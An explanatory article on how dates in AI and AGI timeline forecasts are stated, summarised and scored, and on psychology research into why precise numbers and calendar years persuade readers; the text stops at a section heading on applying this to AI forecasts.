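# Dates in technology predictions: why they persuade and how far AI forecasts deserve the trust

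## What does a date in a technology forecast claim?

A dated forecast is a prediction that a stated event will happen in, by or around a stated time. In AI forecasts, the event is usually the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ between forecasters, but AGI roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Most people see these dates in headlines. The dates come from interviews with heads of AI companies, surveys of expert panels, and models built by a few research groups.

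A typical headline is Nolan's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025), from an article in the business magazine Fortune about a paper from Google's AI laboratory. It names an event and a year, and the word "will" leaves no room for doubt. The photo caption on the same page makes the far weaker claim that human-like AGI "could arrive by 2030". Someone who thinks the chance is one in twenty can honestly write "could".

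A complete dated forecast has three parts: a milestone, a time and a probability. The milestone is the event the forecaster is predicting, and it must be defined clearly enough for people to agree afterwards whether it happened. The time may be a year, a deadline or a range. The probability is how likely the forecaster thinks the milestone is to happen in that time. Headline writers often keep the time, reduce the milestone to a name and drop the probability.

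A headline can state the event, the date and the probability together. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* does this, and the article defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. Further down, the article leaves out the probability and says Legg believes that minimal AGI "could arrive in roughly two years".

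At the other extreme, one entry in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) consists only of the words "AGI 2027." The list, from an annual survey of the field, forecasts nine events for the coming year. Most are events an outsider could check, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule for purchases made by AI agents. The AGI entry has no definition or probability, so two readers could disagree at the end of 2027 about whether it came true and, if it plainly hadn't, about how wrong the forecast was.

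Some forecasts also carry a condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) has the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". (An intelligence explosion is a runaway in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.) The text gives a more exact forecast, that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will "likely" arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best humans and have no AI. If governments did impose such a slowdown and 2027 passed without the milestone, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

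### One belief, several dates

A single predicted year usually stands for a range of possible dates. The probabilities a forecaster gives to every possible arrival date, including "never", make up an arrival distribution. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), a statistics paper, takes the strict view that the forecast is the whole distribution and that any single number only summarizes it.

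The distribution below is invented. Suppose that a forecaster writing at the end of 2026 holds these beliefs about some milestone:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 11% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 74% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 16% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The modal year, or mode, is the most likely year of arrival, which here is 2027. Its probability is only 20%, so a prediction of 2027 has an 80% chance of being wrong. The row for 2031 to 2035 also holds 20%, but that is spread over five years, at about 4% each.

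The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The running total of probability is 45% at the end of 2029 and 54% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030, around late July if 2030's 9% is spread evenly over the year.

An interval is a range of dates with a stated chance of containing the arrival date. The middle half of this distribution, from the 25% point to the 75% point, runs from 2028 to 2036. The 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from mid-2027 to the end of 2050.

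This forecaster could truthfully give a journalist any of three dates: "2027", which is the mode; "around 2030", which is the median; or "probably by 2050", which reflects a 90% chance of arrival by the end of that year. Heard separately, the answers sound as if they came from an alarmist, a moderate and a sceptic, but all three describe the same belief.

The best date for a forecaster to give depends on which errors matter. The mode is best if only naming the exact year counts, and the median is best if every year of error is equally bad. The mean is best if the harm grows with the square of the error, but this distribution has no mean, because "never" has no date to average. (Counting only arrivals by 2050, the mean falls in 2032.) If each year of being caught unready is three times as bad for a planner as each year of preparing too soon, the planner should use the date with a 25% chance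 of arrival before it, which here is in 2028.

Forecasters seldom get instructions on which point of their probability distribution to report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) quotes an observation by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people asked simply to "predict" an outcome may report a mean, a median, a mode or some other point, and the listener cannot tell which. So two forecasters who answer "2027" and "2030" may not disagree about anything, while two who give the same year may disagree because one is reporting a mode and the other a median. Several newspapers made a similar mistake when they compared an old modal year from the *AI 2027* forecasters with a newer median.

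### A real distribution

In its panel surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asks for something close to a full probability distribution over arrival dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The milestone would be reached when more than half of the panel agreed that such a system exists.

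The median expert gave an 80% probability of that happening before 2100. The institute then asked when it would happen, assuming it does, and the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. In its section heading, the institute shortens this to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

Leaving out the "if" makes the heading's date several years earlier than the fuller forecast implies. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, with about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Arrival then becomes as likely as not somewhere in the later 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, since multiplying the middle answers to two questions does not give exactly the middle expert's combined view.

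### Precise, accurate, or neither

Precision is how narrowly someone states a number, and accuracy is how close the number comes to what happens. "14 March 2029" is much more precise than "around 2030", but it is much less accurate if the milestone arrives in November 2030. A forecaster can add precision just by writing down more digits.

Sometimes a precise date only records a forecaster's median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, lists the median dates that two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have held for AGI over the years. Kokotajlo's entry for January 2026 is December 2030, which the group also writes as 2030.95. That figure gives the middle of a distribution to within weeks but doesn't show how wide the distribution is. In the same post, the group writes that "we certainly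 cannot confidently predict a specific year".

The list also shows how much guesswork it takes to convert one kind of statement into another. When Kokotajlo had named only a year, Lifland counted it as the middle of that year. The only record for 2018 was a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and Lifland guessed that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". That guess may be right, but a 30% chance by 2040 also fits a median of 2050, or a belief that machines will probably never match human intelligence.

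### "In", "by" and "as soon as"

"In 2027" covers twelve months, while "by 2027" covers all the time up to a deadline, which could be the start or the end of that year. For the invented forecaster, who is writing at the end of 2026, the chance of arrival by 2027 is 0% if the deadline is the start of the year and 20% if it is the end. The gap between "in" and "by" grows for later years. That forecaster puts the chance of arrival in 2030 at 9% and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at 54%, so a reporter who changes "in" to "by the end of" makes the forecast describe an event six times as likely.

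"As soon as 2027" instead gives the earliest year the speaker thinks possible, without a probability. Anyone who gives 2027 a 1% chance can say it truthfully, and nothing that happens in 2027 can prove them wrong. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still broadly expects AGI around 2030 and now sees 2029 as a possibility. The headline "AGI as soon as 2029" would be accurate, but many readers would take 2029 to be his forecast.

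### What a missed date shows

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, and it doesn't arrive that year. The forecaster had put the chance of that outcome at 70%, so the miss doesn't prove the forecast wrong. It would do so only if the forecaster had said the milestone was certain to arrive in 2027.

The miss is still evidence. If a rival had put the chance at 90%, the rival gave a miss only a 10% chance, while the first forecaster gave it 70%. The miss was therefore seven times as likely under the first forecast, and a reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust the first much more. Another miss of the same kind would raise the ratio to 49 to 1.

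A forecaster's dates also move when a year passes without the milestone, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. If 2027 ends without the milestone in the invented distribution, the forecaster removes that row and scales the remaining 80% up to 100%. The modal year becomes 2028, now at 17.5%, and the median moves from mid-2030 to mid-2032. A newspaper could truthfully report that the forecaster had pushed the date back by two years, although the forecaster's view of the technology had not otherwise changed.

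A series of forecasts makes it possible to score calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance will happen. If ten independent events given a 30% chance all fail to happen, that is strong evidence of poor calibration, because the chance of ten misses would be under 3% if the forecasts were right. Dates for AI milestones are rarely independent. One chip shortage could delay ten milestones at once, so ten misses in AI may be much weaker evidence than ten misses on unrelated matters.

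The State of AI Report (2026) has published forecasts since 2018. It aims to give each one a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and it grades its own forecasts a year later. Of 69 graded forecasts, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were "partials", meaning roughly right in direction but wrong on some condition. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The report applies its deadlines strictly. In 2023 it predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and a year later it graded this a miss, although the prediction eventually came true. It says that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", and most predictions that use "as soon as" fail that test.

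Their record cannot show whether they are well calibrated, though, because the published forecasts carry no probabilities. A 48% hit rate is poor if they were 90% sure of each forecast, but about right if they were 50% sure. The writers point out that most of their forecasts are of unlikely events, where a low hit rate may be respectable, but readers can't check how respectable without the probabilities.

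The scorer can also go wrong, by scoring a forecast as if it gave a different statistic. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a wildly swinging asset price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the prices and gave its true mean every day. Another, the "pessimist", answered 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts the pessimist had the smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards the median, which in this process is less than half the mean. Scorers of AI dates can make the same mistake. If the invented forecaster says "2027", meaning the mode, and the milestone arrives in the summer of 2030, which was the forecaster's median, a scorer may well write down "three years too early".

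### Two questions to keep apart

It takes experiments to test whether a date makes readers believe a forecast more than the evidence supports. Participants would see the same claim with and without a date, or with a rough number in place of an exact one. Whether dated forecasts are inaccurate is a separate question that only a record of forecasts and outcomes can settle.

People who distrust AI dates tend to confuse why a date persuades with whether it is accurate. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms in a recent speech, partly to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. This is evidence that he wanted to persuade, but it has no bearing on whether AGI will arrive around 2030. Overconfidence about a date also doesn't mean that the date is too early, since the milestone may arrive even sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.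 Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts by superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments), AI experts, the public and company leaders against 18 months of progress. Only the company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The other groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

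## Why does a precise number sound more trustworthy than a rough one?

The main explanation is that listeners treat detail as a sign of knowledge. Someone who says "about an hour" seems to be guessing, while someone who says "53 minutes" seems to have checked. The listener infers this from the form of the number, since neither speaker has mentioned any evidence.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the rules behind such inferences in 1975. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and clear, to give as much information as the listener needs but no more, and to say only what they know to be true. Speakers often break these rules, but listeners interpret their words as if they were following them. A speaker who gives more detail than they can support breaks the rule about truth, so a listener who assumes good faith concludes that the speaker can support the detail.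 This is a conversational inference, a conclusion that goes beyond the literal meaning of the words and is based on how someone said them.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, give the example of a friend driving over from another city. If the friend says "I'll be there in 2 hours", arriving after two and a half hours is fine. If the friend says "115 minutes" and is half an hour late, people start to wonder what has happened.

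### One year or 52 weeks

Zhang and Schwarz tested this by changing the unit while keeping the quantity the same. They gave 90 marketing students an announcement about a construction project that would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks". The students then circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The gap between the two dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". (Despite the paper's title, no student in this experiment saw "365 days".)

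Most of the difference was in how late students thought the project might finish. They allowed for a delay of about 97 days when they read "1 year" but only 52 days when they read "52 weeks". People know that building projects overrun, and the finer unit made them expect a shorter overrun.

A similar test about a car repair, with 267 people at the University of Michigan, showed a smaller effect. The gap was 24.8 days for "1 month", 20.6 for "30 days" and 20.3 for "31 days".

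The unit can also change what people choose. Zhang and Schwarz asked 36 people online how long a GPS device's battery would actually last. The average answer was 89 minutes when the claimed life was "up to 2 hours" and 106 minutes when it was "up to 120 minutes". Another 84 people imagined renting a GPS for a difficult 90-minute hike, with a choice between one that lasted up to two hours for $15 and one that lasted up to three hours for $25. When the descriptions were in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, compared with 26% when they were in hours. That makes sense if people expected "2 hours" to mean 89 minutes, which is one minute too short for the hike.

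The size of the numbers can't explain both results. People may have given higher estimates for the battery simply because 120 is a bigger number than 2, but in the construction case the bigger number led students to expect shorter delays.

### Who supplies the number

If people trust precise numbers because they infer that the speaker knows more, precision should stop adding trust when they have no reason to think the speaker knows anything. Zhang and Schwarz told 128 people that a carmaker would release a new car in either "2 years" or "104 weeks", and asked how long any delay would be. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, people expected a delay of 17.6 months if they had read "2 years" and 9.6 months if they had read "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, they expected 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference small enough to be chance.

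This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference between the two results fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant on another measure, the rated chance that the car would launch on time.

In another experiment, 65 people imagined a long power cut. A company with a reputation for honesty promised to restore power within "4 days" or within "96 hours". With "4 days", people gave a 43% chance that power would return by the end of the third day and a 26% chance that it would return on the fourth. With "96 hours", they gave 17% and 49%. When the company had a history of falsifying its financial reports, the unit made no reliable difference to their estimates.

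The "96 hours" promise made people expect the power to return close to the deadline instead of well before it, but it didn't make them more confident that the power would be back by then. They gave the honest company a 69% chance of meeting the "4 days" deadline and a 66% chance of meeting the "96 hours" one.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, compared prices given by a shop with prices calculated by a computer program. They asked 112 Americans to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD drive that it sold for either $30 or $29.75. When the shop gave the price, people guessed $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. For half of the participants, a program appeared to fetch prices from three shops and report their average, again $30 or $29.75, so nobody seemed to have included the cents to convey anything. Those people guessed $7.60 below the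 round price and $8.10 below the precise one, which is not a reliable difference.

One experiment with about 28 people in each condition is weak evidence that a date from a forecasting model persuades people less than a date from a person. People also choose which of a model's results to publish and how many digits to print, so a reader who sees "2030.95" may still take the decimals as a sign of what the forecasters know.

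Detail also has to be relevant to the question to have an effect. In the same paper, Zhang and Schwarz told some participants that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy had made 50.2% of his shots, and told others 50%. The precise figure raised estimates for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0% to 47.3%. It had no reliable effect on estimates for the player ranked 108th, for whom a difference of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters.

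### Precise advisers and precise offers

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed volunteers answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and asked how confident those people were. The volunteers thought people who gave more digits were more confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives the example of answering 20.85 miles rather than 21.

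The researchers then paid 163 people to play a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, the players guessed the prices of items with the help of suggestions from an audience, such as "$60" or "$63". They then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had given precise suggestions. This shows that the players trusted the precise advisers more, but not that those advisers knew more.

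Mason, Lee and colleagues, in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, found a similar pattern in negotiations. An anchor, such as an opening offer, is a number that people see first and that pulls their later estimates towards it. In one experiment, 280 people imagined haggling over a set of bangles in Istanbul. Their counteroffers averaged $9.54 below the asking price when the shopkeeper asked for a round $20, but only $8.17 below it when the shopkeeper asked for $19 or $21. Three more experiments, two about coffee and one about a textbook, showed the same pattern.

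To find out why, they asked 238 people to imagine selling a used car to a buyer who offered $2,000, $1,865 or $2,135. Participants thought a buyer with a precise offer had done more research and had better reasons for the price. This impression accounted for only part of the effect on their counteroffers.

Their evidence that precise offers lead to better deals is weaker. In live negotiations over a car, sellers countered $4,235 above a round opening offer but only $3,197 above a precise one. But the buyers who made precise offers also started about $620 higher, so the sellers had less reason to push the price up. The final price averaged $12,932 after a precise offer and $13,022 after a round one, a $90 difference that could easily be chance.

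### Smaller steps from a precise number

A rival explanation is that people adjust less from a precise number when they make their own estimate. According to Janiszewski and Uy's *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), people start from the number they are given, called the anchor, and move away from it in steps, and a precise anchor makes them think in smaller steps. Suppose someone guesses what a shop paid for an item by taking eight steps down from the shop's price. If the price is $30, they might go down a dollar at a time and reach $22. If it is $29.75, they might go down 25 cents at a time and reach $27.75. (The step sizes are invented.) The precise price has more influence, even though the person never thought about whether the shop could be trusted.

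In all five of Janiszewski and Uy's studies, people adjusted less from precise anchors than from round ones. Chandler (2023) repeated one of these studies, and FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as a success. The main effect appeared again, but an interaction reported in the original paper did not. The shop condition in Zhang and Schwarz's DVD experiment, which they modelled on one of the original studies, also reproduced the main effect.

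The effect looks fairly solid, but researchers disagree about its cause. It disappeared when people saw the same digits from a computer program, which is a problem for the idea that small steps explain everything. Zhang and Schwarz accept that both explanations could be partly right, and Mason and colleagues also allow for both.

The cause affects how easily people can resist a precise forecast. If they assume the speaker has a basis for the extra digits, then learning otherwise should remove most of the effect. If they are instead adjusting from the number in smaller steps, knowing this may not help much.

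### Are listeners right to trust precision?

People who treat precision as a sign of accuracy are partly right. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, asked 40 people to study 40 facts with four-digit answers and then tested them on 20. None of the true answers ended in zero, but people rounded slightly more than half of the answers they gave. For 29 of the 40 people, more precise answers tended to be more accurate. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Precision still gave some information about accuracy, even after the researchers accounted for people's stated confidence.

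Seven participants never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, against 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. They seem to have made up the last digits when they didn't know them. The group is small, but it shows why precision is informative only when speakers round off what they don't know, and misleading otherwise.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) had three groups of about 44 people answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges. People's wider ranges tended to have larger errors (average correlations were between 0.71 and 0.82), so the width of a range was a good guide to how wrong its midpoint might be.

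The ranges people gave were a poor guide to where the truth lay. One group had to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. A forecast of "2028 to 2032" widened that much would run from 1996 to 2064. Expertise may not solve this, since Yaniv and Foster cite research in which business managers gave 90% ranges for questions in their own fields, and only 38% to 58% of those ranges contained the answer.

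### Why a wrong answer can beat a right one

Yaniv and Foster's explanation for these narrow ranges is that a range wide enough to be safe often tells people nothing useful. They had introduced this idea two years earlier, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. A wide estimate is more likely to be accurate and a narrow one is more informative, so anyone who gives an estimate has to trade one against the other. They measured accuracy with this formula:

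normalized error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true value, m is the best guess or the midpoint of the range, and g is the width of the range. The formula compares the size of the miss with the precision the speaker claimed. If m is the midpoint, a range contains the truth whenever the result is between −0.5 and 0.5. In their model, people dislike both a large normalized error and a wide range. Widening the range reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

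In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The researchers told them the true number was 159, so they knew the narrow range was wrong and the wide one was right. Even so, 90% said the narrow one was better. In another case, where the true amount was $22.5 billion, 80% preferred "$18 to $20 billion" to "$20 to $40 billion".

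| Range | True value | Midpoint | Width | Size of miss | Miss divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 countries | 159 | 145 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 50 to 300 countries | 159 | 175 | 250 | 16 | 0.06 |
| $18 to $20 billion | 22.5 | 19 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| $20 to $40 billion | 22.5 | 30 | 20 | 7.5 | 0.38 |

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a listener adds a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of a range's width. The range "140 to 150" then scores 1.4 + 2.3 = 3.7, while "50 to 300" scores 0.06 + 5.5, or about 5.6. Lower scores are better, so the listener prefers the narrower range even though it is wrong.

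The preference is partly reasonable. In both cases only the wide range contains the truth, but the midpoint of the narrow range is closer to it, so someone who needed a single number would have done better with the narrow range. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), who study forecasts of crop prices, make the related point that checking whether a range contained the final price gives only a yes or no, while measuring the forecast's distance from that price shows how far off it was.

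The trade-off becomes a bigger problem when it takes a long time to find out who was right. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an informative answer as soon as they hear it, but can reward an accurate one only once they know the truth. A forecaster who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2031 gets attention immediately, five years before the prediction is tested. A rival who says "some time between 2028 and 2045" is more likely to be right but sounds less useful today. A forecaster who names 2060 may never be held accountable if the date is wrong.

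Admitting uncertainty does help a speaker once people learn the truth. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, told 98 people that two speakers had each misjudged a driving distance by ten miles. One had simply stated the distance, and the other had said he was not certain of it. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right), the first speaker got 2.3 and the uncertain one got 5.3. A forecaster doesn't get this benefit if nobody checks the prediction.

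Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence supported, even though they were free to be as vague as they liked. Any answer they could be confident in would have been too vague to be useful. They could avoid this problem by answering "don't know" when that option was available, but a forecaster whom an interviewer presses to name a year may not feel free to say so.

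People who give a narrow range aren't always overconfident. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mandelkern and a co-author argue that such people may simply be trying to make their guesses informative. This is a reasonable defence of the speaker, but a listener who takes the range literally will still be wrong too often.

### When precision doesn't help

Too much precision can make a speaker look incompetent to a listener who knows the subject. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs in negotiations over property, jewellery, cars and jobs. More precise opening offers worked better with amateurs, but with experts precision helped only up to a point and then backfired, because they took too much of it as a sign that the person making the offer was incompetent. It stopped backfiring when that person explained the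 number in a way that made them look competent. This fits the conversational explanation well, since experts can better judge how much detail anyone could support.

These experiments don't show where that point lies for an AI forecast. The studies of precise numbers concern prices, quantities, facts and short waits, and the longest wait in Zhang and Schwarz's examples was two years. None of them tested a forecast decades ahead. Naming a calendar year may also have effects apart from precision.

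*Context, precision, and social perception* describes two experiments on how people see speakers who say "forty-nine minutes" and those who say "around fifty minutes". The two kinds of speaker made different impressions, which depended heavily on the situation.

People sometimes prefer advisers who express uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. As an exception, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions that people didn't like it when an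 adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

An adviser can sound confident and still admit uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) give the example of an adviser whose best guess is that a stock will rise by 5%, and who is 95% sure that the rise will be between 1% and 9%. Since a forecaster can give both a precise number and a range, one who leaves out the range can't simply blame the audience.

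Other studies do find that overly precise predictions make experts more credible. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) suggested that the conflicting results might arise because people react differently to different kinds of uncertainty. People might take a range as a sign of ignorance when an expert could look up the answer, but as a sign of honesty when the outcome depends on chance. If so, their reaction to a range of AI dates would depend on which kind of uncertainty they think it expresses.

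Claiming to be certain can also reduce trust. Across nine studies with 2,784 people, Teigen and Juanchich found that people often trusted plain statements more than statements the speaker called "certain". One likely reason is that people say "I am certain it is raining" only when someone has disputed it. The results were mixed, though, and depended on the wording. In one study, 70% of people thought that an expert who said "it is certain" that a candidate would win an election was more likely to be right than an expert who made a plain prediction. In a later study that used "I am certain" instead, only 42% did. A headline that says AGI "will" arrive by 2030 uses the plain form, which may be more persuasive than an explicit claim of certainty.

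Finally, people can find a precise number convincing and still forget it. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, showed 1,047 people short news stories containing either precise numbers, such as 41,282 applicants to a university, or round ones, such as 40,000. They asked people to recall the numbers, counting an answer as roughly correct if it was within 10% of the precise figure. Readers of round numbers had never seen that figure, but 68% of their answers were roughly correct, against 49% for readers of precise numbers. The gap was wider, at 60% against 27%, when people had to use the numbers to work something out, such as the university's acceptance rate.

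## Does naming a year make a prediction feel nearer and more believable?

Naming a year probably makes an event feel slightly nearer, but the evidence that it makes people believe the event will happen is much weaker. Most studies of nearness are about money, waiting and the age of things people buy. In an experiment on AI forecasts, the nearest dates didn't worry people the most.

### Dates and waits

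Most people would rather have £100 today than £100 next year. Economists call this time discounting, which means valuing a reward less because it comes later. (Discounting a forecast, by contrast, means believing it less strongly than it is stated.) People discount a later reward less when they see its date than when they see how long they would have to wait for it, which is known as the date/delay effect.

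Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, first reported that people are more willing to wait for money when they see a date instead of a length of time. In June 2003 they asked 90 students at the London School of Economics to choose between a smaller sum and a larger, later one. One group saw dates, as in a choice between £370 on 26 September 2003 and £450 on 25 June 2004. A second group saw the same sums with waits of 4 and 13 months, and a third saw waits of 17 and 56 weeks. Across four such choices, students chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time when they saw dates, 27% when they saw months and 19% when they saw weeks.

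Each choice says something about how steeply a person discounts. Someone who finds £370 and £450 equally attractive, with nine months between them, has this yearly discount factor:

(370 / 450)^(1 / 0.75) = 0.77

Someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.77 values £1 that comes a year later at only 77p. Anyone who waits for the £450 instead of taking the £370 has a factor above that. Sixty per cent of the students who saw dates chose to wait, compared with 29% of those who saw months and 14% of those who saw weeks.

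The effect was just as clear with real money. Read and colleagues told 60 students that two of them would receive one of the sums they chose, on the day they chose. Students chose the later sum 65% of the time when the delay was given as a date, compared with 22% when it was given as a length of time.

The effect of naming a date almost disappeared when students saw the date and the wait together. In another experiment, students chose the later sum 40% of the time when shown only dates, 19% when shown only waits and 21% when shown both. If AI forecasts work the same way, adding "four years from now" to a headline with "by 2030" in it would remove most of any effect the date has.

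Precision doesn't explain these results well. Read and colleagues thought people might see a date as a firmer promise, since "on August 3" sounds more definite than "in two months". But weeks are more precise than months, and students who saw the wait in weeks were no more patient. Stating the wait alongside the date also made students less patient, though it doesn't make the promise less definite. So the date/delay effect seems separate from people's trust in precise numbers.

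*Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (Bröder and Krauß) reports that other researchers have replicated the date/delay effect several times, and cites a review in *Understanding the date–delay effect* (Ortiz Fernández, Parra Oller and colleagues, 2025).

### Does a date look closer?

One possible cause is that people underestimate how far away a date is. In a quick test of this on 8 December, Read and colleagues told MIT students that a 12-week-old boy weighed 13 pounds and asked what he would weigh later. The students guessed 29.3 pounds for "when he is 36 weeks old" but only 24.7 pounds for "on May 5", as if the date left him less time to grow.

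The date printed in the paper did leave the boy less time to grow. He would turn 36 weeks old on about 25 May, nearly three weeks after 5 May. The date therefore allowed roughly 12% less growing time, but the students who saw it expected 28% less growth, so the shorter time might explain only part of the difference.

Bröder and Krauß published a better test in 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to rate periods on a scale from "very short" to "very long", but people can use such a scale differently. To demonstrate this problem, Bröder and Krauß had 98 people each rate one period. On average, those who saw "3 h and 50 min" rated it as longer than others rated "2 and a half days".

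They therefore used a task with right and wrong answers. On each trial, 140 participants had six seconds to say which of two periods was shorter. Someone taking part on 5 January might see "21 days" and "January 29". The correct answer is "21 days", because 29 January is 24 days away. The date was the shorter period in half of the trials, but participants chose the date in 64% of them.

From these answers, Bröder and Krauß estimated the point at which people would be evenly split. A wait of about 83 days seemed as long as the time until a date 100 days away, a ratio of 83%. A ratio of 100% would mean that the wording made no difference. In a second experiment, with 80 participants, the ratio was 93%.

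The two estimates are quite far apart, and the researchers trust the second more. The first experiment used only ratios from 85% to 115%, so its estimate of 83% fell outside the tested range. The second covered 55% to 145%. The researchers also asked half of the participants in the second experiment which period was longer, which ruled out that people simply liked picking the date.

A difference of 7% is small. If it held over longer periods, which nobody has shown, a milestone ten years away would feel about eight months closer when a forecaster gave the year. The participants also had no time to calculate, and Bröder and Krauß expect people would do much better, perhaps perfectly, if they had time. A reader who sees "2030" in December 2026 can easily subtract 2026 from 2030.

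The longest period in either experiment was under a year. A result more relevant to AI forecasts comes from *From Distance to Ambiguity Perception* (2026), in the July issue of the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making. The paper reports five experiments with waits of 15, 105 and 450 days. Dates made people more willing to wait over both short and long periods, but apparently for different reasons. At 15 days, a date seemed closer than the same wait stated as a length of time, and this accounted for the effect. At 450 days, the date no longer seemed closer, but people found the timing more ambiguous, and that ambiguity accounted for their greater patience.

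A plausible reason why ambiguity makes people patient is that someone with only a vague idea of how long they will wait thinks less about the wait and more about the money.

Most AI forecasts look more than 450 days ahead. If the finding applies to them, "2030" gives people a vaguer sense of how far off the event is than "in four years" does, but doesn't make it feel nearer.

### Calendar years

*When ‘year’ feels near* (Sirwani, Sokolova and Shu, 2025) found that people perceive a period as shorter when they see a calendar year, such as "2015", than when they see its length, such as "10 years". The researchers ran seven experiments and analysed whiskey auctions (50,916 of them, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*).

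Real prices also varied with the wording. UBC Sauder's *Time warp* (2026) reports that bottles of whiskey sold for about 9% more when the seller gave the whiskey's age as a number of years. For used goods on Craigslist, which lose value with age, sellers made roughly 17% more when they gave the year of purchase instead. Sellers chose their own wording, so the items may have differed in other ways. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the wording itself matters.

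Sirwani and colleagues think the cause is how people perceive numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the number, while going from 2020 to 2021 increases it by only 0.05%. If people perceive numbers in roughly this way, 2026 and 2036 seem close together, while "10 years" seems like a long time.

The prices concern how old something is, not the timing of a future event. Sirwani told UBC Sauder that the same logic applies to the future, and the Harvard page advises anyone who wants a goal to feel close to say "by 2030" rather than "in the next four years". That advice is reasonable, but whiskey auction prices can't show that it works for goals.

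The effect may also depend on which unit the year replaces. The Association for Psychological Science's *Framing Time in Days, Not Years, Could Spur Action Toward Goals* describes research in which future events seemed closer when people counted the time in days instead of months, or in months instead of years. So "2030" might feel nearer than "four years" but further away than "1,500 days". The size of the number can't explain the research result, since smaller units give larger numbers.

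### From money to AI forecasts

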